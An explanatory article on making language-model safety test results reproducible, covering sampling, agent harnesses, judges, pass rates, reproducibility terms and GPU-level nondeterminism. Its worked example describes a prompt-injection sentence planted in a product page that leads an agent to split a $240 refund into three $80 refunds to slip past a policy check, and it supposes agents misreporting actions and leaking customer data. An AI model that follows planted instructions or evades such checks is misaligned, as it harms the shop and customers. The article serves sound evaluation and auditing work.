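# Reproducing the safety test results of language models: stored evidence, audit trails and score trends

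## What a safety test of a language model measures and reports

A safety test of a language model puts the model through a set of prepared situations and counts how often its behaviour stays within stated limits. Some situations are plain requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a phishing site. Others are ordinary work in which a wrong step would lose somebody money or expose their private information. Developers test models before release, and companies test the products they build on them. Much of this work once produced examples rather than numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, increasingly produces rates. They also observe that people use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

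Such a rate is a count of what one system did on one date, as labelled by one procedure. Each output also depends partly on chance. The rate is therefore not a property of the model in the way that a boiling point is a property of a liquid.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software then draws one of them. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls this sampling. Wollowski's *Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the new token is then added to the text, and the longer text is the input for the next draw. A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for those after it, so a reply that opens with "Sure" usually continues quite differently from one that opens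 with "Sorry".

In greedy decoding, software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models* continue "The city of Paris is" greedily with "the capital of France". Unrestricted sampling yields "accordion Tuesday gravel", because a vocabulary contains many improbable tokens and one is sometimes drawn. Two common settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

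Temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The model first gives each token w a score s(w), and the software converts scores into probabilities with the temperature T as a divisor:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens w′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "approved" with a score of 2 and "declined" with a score of 1. At temperature T = 1, the probability of "approved" is 0.73. It rises to 0.88 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1, so temperature 0 in practice means greedy decoding.

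A seed is the number that a computer's random-number generator starts from. The same seed gives the same series of "random" numbers and so, in principle, the same draws. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, introduced a seed setting in 2023 and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs in its guide. Microsoft, whose cloud service offered the same setting, warned that responses could still vary when the seed and everything else stayed the same, because of the hardware and software that serve the model.

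The strongest commercial models no longer offer most of these controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and its migration guide adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra offers no way to switch the reasoning off. Testers can still set the reasoning effort, which governs how much reasoning the model generates before its answer. If they leave it unset, they get the provider's default, which can differ between models. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request without an effort setting runs at medium on that model but ran at high on Claude Opus 5. Models with public weights, which testers can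 run on their own machines, still offer all the older settings.

### From model to agent

A model only outputs text. An agent is a model together with code that acts on that text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which processes inputs and carries out the model's requests, from an evaluation harness, which starts the tests and records every step. Since a fault in either can change the score, the word "harness" can cover both, meaning the code around the model that builds prompts, executes tool calls, and starts and records runs.

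Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent with tools to search a document store, issue refunds and send email. The document store holds the refund rules and product pages. When a customer writes in, the harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and passages from the document store. Fetching passages and placing them in the model's input is called retrieval. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, for instance a refund of $80 on a certain order. The harness then executes the call.

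Before a call runs, a policy check, which is a program outside the model, permits the action, blocks it, or refers it to a person. Each such result is a policy decision. The shop's check permits any single refund of up to $100, refers larger ones to an employee, and blocks email to any address that does not belong to the customer. Commercial platforms have similar checks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since 7 October 2026 the web-fetching tool of its hosted agents has opened only addresses that have already appeared in certain places in the session, such as a user's message or a search result. A call for any other address returns an error to the agent, and the error becomes part of the model's input. A policy decision thus affects what the model outputs next as well as whether the action is carried out.

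### From scenario to score

A scenario is one prepared situation, with a starting state and a criterion for success. A run is one execution of a scenario, from the first input to the final state. In one of the shop's scenarios, a customer demands a $240 refund for a coffee machine long after the return deadline, and someone has planted a sentence in a product page that tells the agent to split large refunds into small ones. A run might go as follows.

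1. The harness resets a test copy of the shop's database and passes the customer's message to the model.
2. The model calls the search tool, and the document store returns the refund rules along with the doctored page.
3. The model calls for a refund of $240. The policy check refers it to an employee, and the harness reports this back to the model.
4. In a safe run, the model tells the customer that an employee will decide. In an unsafe one, it follows the planted sentence and calls for three refunds of $80, each of which the policy check permits.
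5. The run ends, and the harness saves the final state of the database and the trace, the step-by-step record of the run.

A judge then labels the run as pass or fail. The judge can be a program that adds up the refunds in the database, a second language model that reads the trace against written instructions, or a person. The label can depend on whether the judge checks what the agent said or what it did, because the two can differ. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking when the database contains no reservation. A refund agent could similarly say it has refused a refund after sending the money. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation combines several checks. Code confirms that the agent called the identity check, refunded no more than 100 and left the ticket resolved, while a language model assesses the tone and whether the answer was based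 on the retrieved policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function J that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if not. They distinguish J from s, the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke the company's policy. Testers can rarely observe s, so they report J and hope it approximates s.

Testers must also decide which labels count as a pass. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to each of four small models 20 times and had a judge label each response as refuse, partial or comply. The judge labelled 83.1% of responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliance. The model's pass rate is 83.1% if partial answers count as unsafe and 94.0% if they count as safe.

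An agent with a policy check raises a similar problem. Suppose the model tries to email one customer's address to another customer, and the check blocks the email. The shop's judge scores the final state, so the run passes because nothing leaked. A judge that scored the model's conduct would fail it. Either choice is defensible, but scoring the final state measures the whole deployed system, while scoring conduct measures the model inside it.

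The pass rate is the share of runs or scenarios that the judge labels as safe. Security researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge labels as successful. If every scenario is an attack and is run exactly once, the two rates add up to 100%.

When a test runs each scenario more than once, the result depends on the counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually counts goals reached rather than attempts that worked, so a harmful request tried many times counts as a success if any try gets through. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works on 1% of tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had credited its own attack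 with the best of 392 responses per request and a rival attack with a single response, and had reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. Because the two rates measure different things, the gap between them is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

A defender who wants consistency can use the same arithmetic. Anthropic calls the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k, and notes that an agent with a 75% success rate per run succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. In a safety test, where a run succeeds if the attack fails, pass^3 is 100% minus the attacker's best-of-three rate. The shop uses the simplest rule, one run per scenario.

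### What the score depends on

Every part of this arrangement can move the figure, including parts that nobody would think of as "the model".

| The score depends on | In the refund agent's test |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the model that answered the calls |
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions on refunds, privacy and tone |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort, and temperature, top-p and seed where the provider accepts them |
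| Harness | The code that builds prompts, executes tool calls, resets the database and ends a run |
| Document store | The refund rules and product pages, and the search that selects passages from them |
| Tools | The search, refund and email functions, with the descriptions that the model receives |
| Policy rules | The $100 limit and the restriction on email addresses |
| Scenarios | The 400 situations, their starting states and their criteria for a pass |
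| Judge | The database check, and any judging model with its own version, instructions and settings |
| Date | The day of the test, and with it whatever the provider and other outside services were running |

Some of these effects are large. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran several versions of the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B, each of which a careful researcher might reasonably have written. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the numerical precision of the model's weights, the filter on permitted characters, and the template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The rate was 47% without a system prompt.

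The harness and the judge can affect the score even more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of ability rather than safety. An Anthropic researcher then found that the judge had rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Sampling affects the total less but visibly changes single cases. In Larsen's experiment, changing only the temperature and seed altered the label on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

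To let others repeat the experiment, Larsen lists the inference software and its version, the type of graphics processor, the batch size, the limit of 512 output tokens, and the temperature of each judge, one of which ran at its provider's default. The test had no system prompt, documents, tools or policy rules, so a test of an agent needs a longer list.

### Two figures on a dashboard

The shop runs its agent through the 400 scenarios every month and puts only the result on a dashboard. The agent passed 372 scenarios (93.0%) in January and 384 (96.0%) in February, so failures fell from 28 to 16. These two results leave three questions open for a manager who would like to report that the agent has become safer.

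If the shop ran the 400 scenarios again on the January system, the result might differ from January's figure, because newly sampled responses could turn some passes into failures and vice versa.

An auditor who arrives in June and doubts the figure of 372 needs evidence to examine. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the attack success rate as "session-specific" and warns that an audit may not be able to reproduce it.

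The agent passed twelve more scenarios in February than in January. It may have become safer, but a more lenient judge, an edited document store, a tighter policy rule or chance could also have produced the increase.

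## What it means to reproduce a result when outputs are random

Suppose the auditor who doubts January's figure of 372 reruns the same 400 scenarios on a faithful copy of the January system, and 369 pass. The shop takes this as confirmation. The auditor objects that the total and some of the individual labels are different. They are using two different meanings of "reproduce", which has at least five in ordinary use.

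Suppose the agent passes 360 of the scenarios every time, fails 16 every time, and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 24, though neither of them could observe this directly. The agent then passes an average of 372 scenarios per run.

### Five things called reproduction

Reproducing an output exactly means getting the same text, token for token. The tester must hold fixed the model version, the full input, the sampling settings, the seed, and the software and hardware that serve the model. For an agent, every retrieved passage and tool response must also match. This standard is useful for checking changes to the test harness. If a programmer rewrites the code that saves files and the outputs change, the rewrite has affected something it should not have. The standard is too strict for judging safety, since "I can't approve that" and "I cannot approve that" are different outputs but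 the same decision. Even for ordinary numerical work, the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) allows for agreement within a range in some cases, for instance because parallel processors can give slightly different averages from the same data.

Two systems have the same distribution of outputs if every possible output is as probable on one as on the other. To test for this, the tester holds fixed everything that affects the probabilities and lets the seed vary. A single pair of outputs can't show that the distributions differ, so the tester needs repeated runs whose results would be very unlikely under one distribution. If a scenario passes ten times out of ten on one system and fails ten times out of ten on the other, and both systems have the same pass probability p, the probability of that result is p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is never more than about one in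 a million. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because ten runs will miss a behaviour with a 1% probability about 90% of the time. A company needs this kind of reproduction when it relies on a test of one system to make a decision about another, such as the copy that customers use.

A weaker requirement, suited to routine monitoring, is that a repeat gives the same pass rate within a stated margin. The tester keeps the system, the scenarios, the judge and the counting rule fixed, and states the margin beforehand. A repeat outside the margin counts against the claim, and several such repeats refute it. With a margin of five scenarios, a re-run of the refund agent with 369 passes reproduces a result of 372. About 98% of re-runs would fall within that margin, between 367 and 377 passes, but the shop cannot work this out from one run. It could use the exact binomial interval that Beyer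 and colleagues recommend, which gives 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes on 150 prompts and 90.0% to 95.3% for the shop's 372 passes out of 400. The shop's interval is wider than five scenarios either way because it estimates how the agent would do on new scenarios of the same kind. The tester should therefore state whether the margin applies to the same scenarios or new ones.

Often a manager only needs a repeat to reach the same conclusion, such as that the failure rate is below the release threshold. Somebody must choose the question and the threshold before seeing the result, and both must then stay fixed. The team, the harness and even the individual scenarios may change. A repeat on the other side of the threshold refutes the conclusion, or at least shows that it was fragile. With a limit of 10% failures, January's 28 failures and February's 16 support the same decision although the rates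 differ. With a limit of 7%, January's 28 just qualify and the auditor's 31 do not, although the two pass rates agree within the margin. Because 42% of re-runs of this agent would exceed the 7% limit, the shop would need more runs before it could rely on the decision.

The remaining sense involves no new outputs from the agent. An auditor applies January's judge and counting rule to the stored traces of January's 400 runs and checks that the total is 372. Any other total refutes the claim. Of the five, only this one tests January's own result, and an audit needs it to establish that the published figure follows from the evidence. A program that adds up refunds should give exactly the same labels again, but a model used as judge may not. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that some borderline items received different verdicts on identical requests, even when the judge had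 to take the most probable token every time. If the shop also keeps the judge's original labels, the auditor can at least check the count.

### Re-running, replay and re-scoring

A company that says it has "reproduced" a test may have re-run it, replayed it or re-scored it. Re-running executes the scenarios again and draws new outputs, so it can test the first four claims above. Replaying steps through a stored run with recorded responses in place of live ones. In the run with three $80 refunds, a replay could feed the model's recorded tool calls to the policy check and confirm that the check permits them. That tests the code around the model, but not how often the model would make those calls. Re-scoring applies a judge to stored outputs, either the old judge to test the old score or a new one to measure how much the score depended on the judge.

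*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes deterministic controls from reproducible replay, which are easily confused in test reports. A deterministic control, such as temperature 0 or a seed, can reduce random variation within one snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Reproducible replay would require a guarantee that the same snapshot will still be available later. Despite its name, replay is a kind of re-running, because a live model generates new outputs.

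A model can have a lasting snapshot or accept a seed without doing both. If an auditor reruns a January test in June with the same prompts and seed, but the provider has since moved the model name to a newer version, the seed controls sampling from the wrong model. If the original snapshot is still available but does not accept a seed, the auditor will probably not get the same tokens, but can still test the distribution, the pass rate and the conclusion. A lasting snapshot is therefore more useful than a seed for safety work.

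Abraham and Bucknall give no credit for a temperature setting alone. They look for documentation or observed behaviour showing that repeated requests give consistent outputs. They also note that retrieval settings, system prompts and safety classifiers can change while the model name stays the same. A snapshot of the model alone would therefore not reproduce January's refund agent if the shop had since edited its refund rules.

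### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Metrology, the science of measurement, had terms for varying results long before language models existed. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines them in the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Under repeatability conditions, the same operators repeat a measurement over a short period, with the same procedure, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility conditions include different locations, operators and measuring systems, and JCGM adds that a specification should give the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as practical. Repeatability and reproducibility are the precision of measurement under these respective conditions, meaning how closely the repeated values agree, so both are matters of degree.

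*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies these definitions to computing and illustrates them first with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings of the ring range from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of the difference seems to come from a change in the ring itself, because conservators removed dirt and corrosion in 1991. Different scales may explain some of the rest. The other example is a program that grades essays by language learners. The original team reported a score of 0.726 out of 1 for the program. Another researcher ran the same code with the same fixed seed and got 0.680 on one computer setup and 0.722 on another, a difference large enough to be taken for an impressive improvement in much of the field.

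Belz's remedy is to measure repeatability first. The tester repeats the measurement with nothing deliberately changed, then varies a condition and attributes only the additional spread to it. Belz expresses the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient works badly for pass rates near 100%. If five runs of the shop's test give 372, 369, 374, 371 and 373 passes, the standard deviation is 1.9 scenarios, which is 0.5% of the average number of passes but 7% of the average number of failures. The same test can look very stable or rather unstable depending on which the shop counts, so the shop should report the spread in scenarios.

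Computer scientists borrowed terms from metrology and changed their meaning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results others have obtained again. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result if it uses the original authors' artifacts, such as code and data, and replicates it if it develops its own. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the range of terms "bewildering" and notes that ACM's definitions do not quite match the metrological ones they are meant to follow.

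The National Academies distinguish reproducing from replicating by the data used instead of by the team. Reproducing a result means recomputing it from the same data and code, while replicating it means collecting new data on the same question. Re-running a test could count as either, because the prompts are the same data but the outputs are new. The National Academies ask researchers to keep the outputs of random steps that cannot be reproduced in principle, which suggests treating sampled outputs as data. If sampled outputs are data, the terms apply to the refund test as follows.

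| What happens | JCGM | ACM since 2020 | ACM before 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop re-runs its test the same week | Repeatability | Repeatability | Repeatability | Replicability |
| An auditor re-runs it with the shop's harness | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |
| An auditor builds a new harness for the same question | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
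| An auditor re-scores the stored traces | No term, as nobody measures the agent again | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Its glossary defines this as the ability to obtain "consistent" results with the same input data, techniques, code and conditions, without specifying how close the results must be. A developer might point to an archive that yields the same score again, or to a second test that led to the same release decision. These are very different assurances, so a regulator would do well to ask which one the developer is offering.

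### Three hard cases

Even if the auditor's repeat had passed exactly 372 scenarios, the refund agent's two lists of failures would normally differ. Each list would contain the 16 scenarios that always fail and 12 of the unstable ones, and on average only six of those 12 would appear on both lists. The two runs would therefore typically give different results on 12 scenarios without any change in the agent.

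Worse, all of January's 28 failures might be improper refunds, while all 28 in the repeat might be leaks of private information. The pass rate and any conclusion based only on the total would be the same, but the agent would be behaving differently and the shop would have a different problem to fix. The National Academies propose comparing two sets of measurements by their averages, their spread, and the likelihood that both came from one underlying distribution. All three comparisons could miss the change if the auditor applies them only to totals. Running each scenario several times and comparing the results scenario by scenario would reveal it.

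A re-run can reproduce a result exactly and repeat the fault that made it wrong. Suppose the harness fails to reset the test database, so the coffee machine already counts as refunded. The model follows the planted sentence and requests three refunds, but the refund tool rejects them as duplicates. Because no money moves, the judge labels the run as a pass. A re-run with every condition kept the same could give the same tokens, the same database and the same pass. All five kinds of reproduction would succeed, but the claim that the agent handles this scenario safely would still be false.

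The National Academies likewise note that if a second researcher re-runs source code that contains a mistake, the results will be consistent but incorrect. Sharing the code gives others a chance to find the mistake. One attempt to reproduce earlier results in economics revealed errors in a statistics program that many researchers used. In the shop's case, somebody could find the fault by reading the trace, which clearly shows the three refund calls. A second harness, built independently, might also expose the fault, so agreement between two independently built harnesses is better evidence than agreement between two copies of the same one.

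In one of 10,000 runs of a scenario, the shop's agent emails a list of customers to a stranger. The shop runs the scenario another 10,000 times, and it doesn't happen again. An engineer might reasonably call the result irreproducible and set it aside. Experimenters distrust effects that appear only once because instrument faults are also rare and often don't recur.

The failed repeat is weak evidence, however. If the true probability is one in 10,000, another 10,000 runs will contain no such email 37% of the time. It would take about 30,000 runs to bring that figure down to 5%, and even 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence against a probability of one in 100,000. For the first batch alone, the exact interval used earlier runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For a shop with a million such conversations a year, that means between about three and 560 leaked lists a year.

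The claim that the agent sent the email in that run is separate from the claim that it still has some probability of doing so again. The trace is the evidence for the first claim, which no number of clean runs can contradict, although a corrupted file or a harness fault could. The second claim may be false, because a temporary fault at the provider could have caused the email and since disappeared. Clean runs alone can hardly distinguish such a fault from chance.

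In a better test, the shop restores the stored run to the point just before the email and lets the same snapshot continue from there 200 times. If the model sends the list in ten of them, the event was a fairly common response to a rare situation, and the shop has reproduced it in the sense that matters for a repair. If the model never sends it, the probability from that point could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the trace is intact and shows no sign of a fault, the event is better described as a "rare event of uncertain frequency" than as "irreproducible". If the shop has lost the trace, it has only an unconfirmed report.

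### Whether random outputs make safety results unscientific

Sceptics of safety testing can turn all this into a general objection:

1. A result is scientific only if other people can reproduce it.
2. To reproduce a result is to obtain identical outputs under identical conditions.
3. The outputs of language models are partly random, so identical conditions do not guarantee identical outputs.
4. Therefore nobody can reliably reproduce a safety result, and safety results are unscientific.

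The first premise is close to what most scientists believe. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) opens by stating that an experimental result is not fully established until somebody can independently reproduce it. This is debatable for unique events, but a pass rate is not a unique event. The third premise is true of most models in commercial use.

A safety test result can be reproduced even if the individual outputs differ, because the result is a rate or a decision and the outputs are the observations behind it. Physicists measure the half-life of a radioactive element very precisely, although nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. In metrology, reproducibility is a measure of how much results vary. The National Academies ask whether results are consistent given the uncertainty inherent in the system under study. Under ACM's rules, exact agreement is "not required, or even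 expected", as long as results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and the differences don't change the main claims.

A sceptic can still argue, without appealing to randomness, that many published safety results are hard to reproduce because the testers gave no margin of error, recorded too few of the conditions, or tested a system that outsiders can no longer identify. That complaint is often justified. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers on attacks and defences rarely report uncertainty. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the model now in use is the one in the safety report. But these are faults in testing and reporting, and testers can correct most of them. For example, until the shop adds a margin of error to its 93.0%, an auditor who repeats the test and gets 91% cannot tell whether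 the two results disagree.

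## Why identical requests give different outputs and different safety verdicts

If the refund agent's model draws its tokens at random, two runs of the same test can fail different scenarios. But outputs also vary at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token, because rounding in the model's calculations can change with the number of other people using the same server. Temperature 0 therefore doesn't make a safety test repeatable on most commercial services, though testers who know only about the random draws often expect it to.

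### From rounding errors to different text

A computer stores most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1012. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, and loses the other two fours in the same way, ending with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

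Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if the 1 is added between them. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

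The order varies because a server processes many customers' requests together, in batches of varying size. The graphics processor (GPU) has many parts that work in parallel, and the software divides the arithmetic to keep most of them busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains one request, the software splits the sum between two parts of the GPU, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, there is enough work to give each part whole requests, so a single part adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the three-digit numbers above, the same request would give 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

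This is how another customer's traffic can change a reply:

1. The load on the server determines how many requests it processes in one batch.
2. The batch size determines how the GPU divides its sums, and so the order of addition.
3. The order of addition slightly changes the scores that the model assigns to candidate tokens.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one on top.
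5. The new token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the two texts diverge from that point on.

Near-ties between possible next words are common enough to matter. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question twice without random sampling, and the answers were identical up to a certain word. For that next word, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

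The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

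A common explanation for the different outputs, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. They argue that computing a model's output does not normally involve sums that depend on which part finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. But customers cannot observe or repeat each other's requests, so the outputs look random to them.

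The fix is good evidence for this account. The researchers rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware, also fit this account.

### What identical outputs cost

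Batch invariance slows generation because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test on a small model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. The time to generate one more token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, and the number of requests a server could handle fell by up to 74%.

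Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. They observe that most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, which limits the overhead to requests that need identical outputs.

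Open-source serving software adopted batch invariance quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced it for one such program, SGLang, within two weeks of the Thinking Machines post. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* covers another widely used program, vLLM. It still describes the feature as a beta that users must switch on themselves, and lists the hardware and models it supports. A shop that rents its model from a commercial provider can't switch batch invariance on. It also doesn't know the load on the provider's server, which presumably differs between a January night and the December sales.

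Even a batch-invariant server can give a different output on a different type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90% of problems in BF16 but on only 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16 (fewer than three of the 30 problems) and zero in FP32. The two models that do not reason at length varied by less than 2 points. Long reasoning contains more tokens and therefore more near-ties.

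FP32 takes twice the memory and time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model in BF16 and convert each part to FP32 just before using it, a method they call LayerCast. LayerCast makes rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse a near-tie, but the order of addition still depends on the GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications with LayerCast on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and none gave identical results on all three. When they used the same order of addition on every type of GPU, all seven results agreed to the last bit, and the models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast.

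Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause of variation. The template that formats prompts for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, the model received different tokens although the testers had changed nothing. The date change alone made outputs appear to diverge between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, and the divergence disappeared once the researchers held the date constant. The refund agent has a worse version of this problem because it needs today's date to apply a return deadline. A tester should compare the complete inputs before attributing differences to the hardware.

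### Repeated requests to hosted models

Most testers use hosted models, where they see the combined effect of all these causes but cannot separate them. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five hosted models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running every set ten times with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

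They also computed a more extreme range. The upper end counts a question as correct if any of the ten answers was correct, and the lower end only if all ten were. For the model Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, this range ran from 3% to 75%. No run scored close to 3%, so the range is a poor guide to what a second test would give. It does show how many questions got both right and wrong answers across the ten runs, even though the total score stayed fairly steady.

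The wording of the outputs varied much more than the answers. On one set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but produced the same text for only 36.8%. Longer outputs were less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time. This fits the explanation that batching causes the variation, although they could only speculate about what the commercial providers were doing.

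Newer models still show the effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm sent a small set of harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. Replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeatability can therefore differ widely between models from the same provider, even at the same temperature.

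### How often the safety verdict changes

A model's text can vary between runs without changing the safety verdict. In the October 2026 version of Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text with all five seeds at temperature 0 for only 17.6% of harmful prompts, but its safety label changed on just 9.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text was identical for 73.4% of prompts and the label changed on 5.1%.

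Larsen's 20 responses per prompt came from four temperatures with five seeds each. With 876 prompts and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, that makes 70,080 responses. A stability index measures how far the responses to one prompt agree:

stability index = number of responses with the most common label / 20

One request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so its index is 9/20 = 0.45. A prompt whose responses all have the same label has an index of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

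A flip is a weaker condition because it requires only one deviating label. The flip rate therefore rises with the number of responses. The last column below is not comparable with the others because it covers all 20 responses per prompt, while each of the others covers five.

| Share of prompts with a flip | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
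| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Some of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, a distinction many tests would not make. With only two labels, the average flip rate over all 20 responses falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they count as safe. The judge also causes some flips by labelling identical texts differently, including at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. The remaining flip rate is still considerable for a test that runs each prompt once.

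Instability varies widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests unstable, with an average index of 0.568. The share was 22% for hacking and 20% for misinformation, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. A plausible reason is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but much less on whether reciting a song lyric is harmful. Larsen also reports that prompts that models comply with more often are less stable. This partly follows from how the two are measured, because a prompt that a model always refuses has zero compliance and perfect stability.

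The paper's figures have changed between versions since it first appeared in 2025, and the October 2026 version still contains discrepancies. It gives the error rate of single responses as 7.5% in one place and 7.6% in another. More seriously, its category percentages imply 132 unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, while none of its overall figures implies more than about 125. Copyright probably does rank highest, because its lead over the other categories is so large, but anyone who quotes an exact percentage should give the version.

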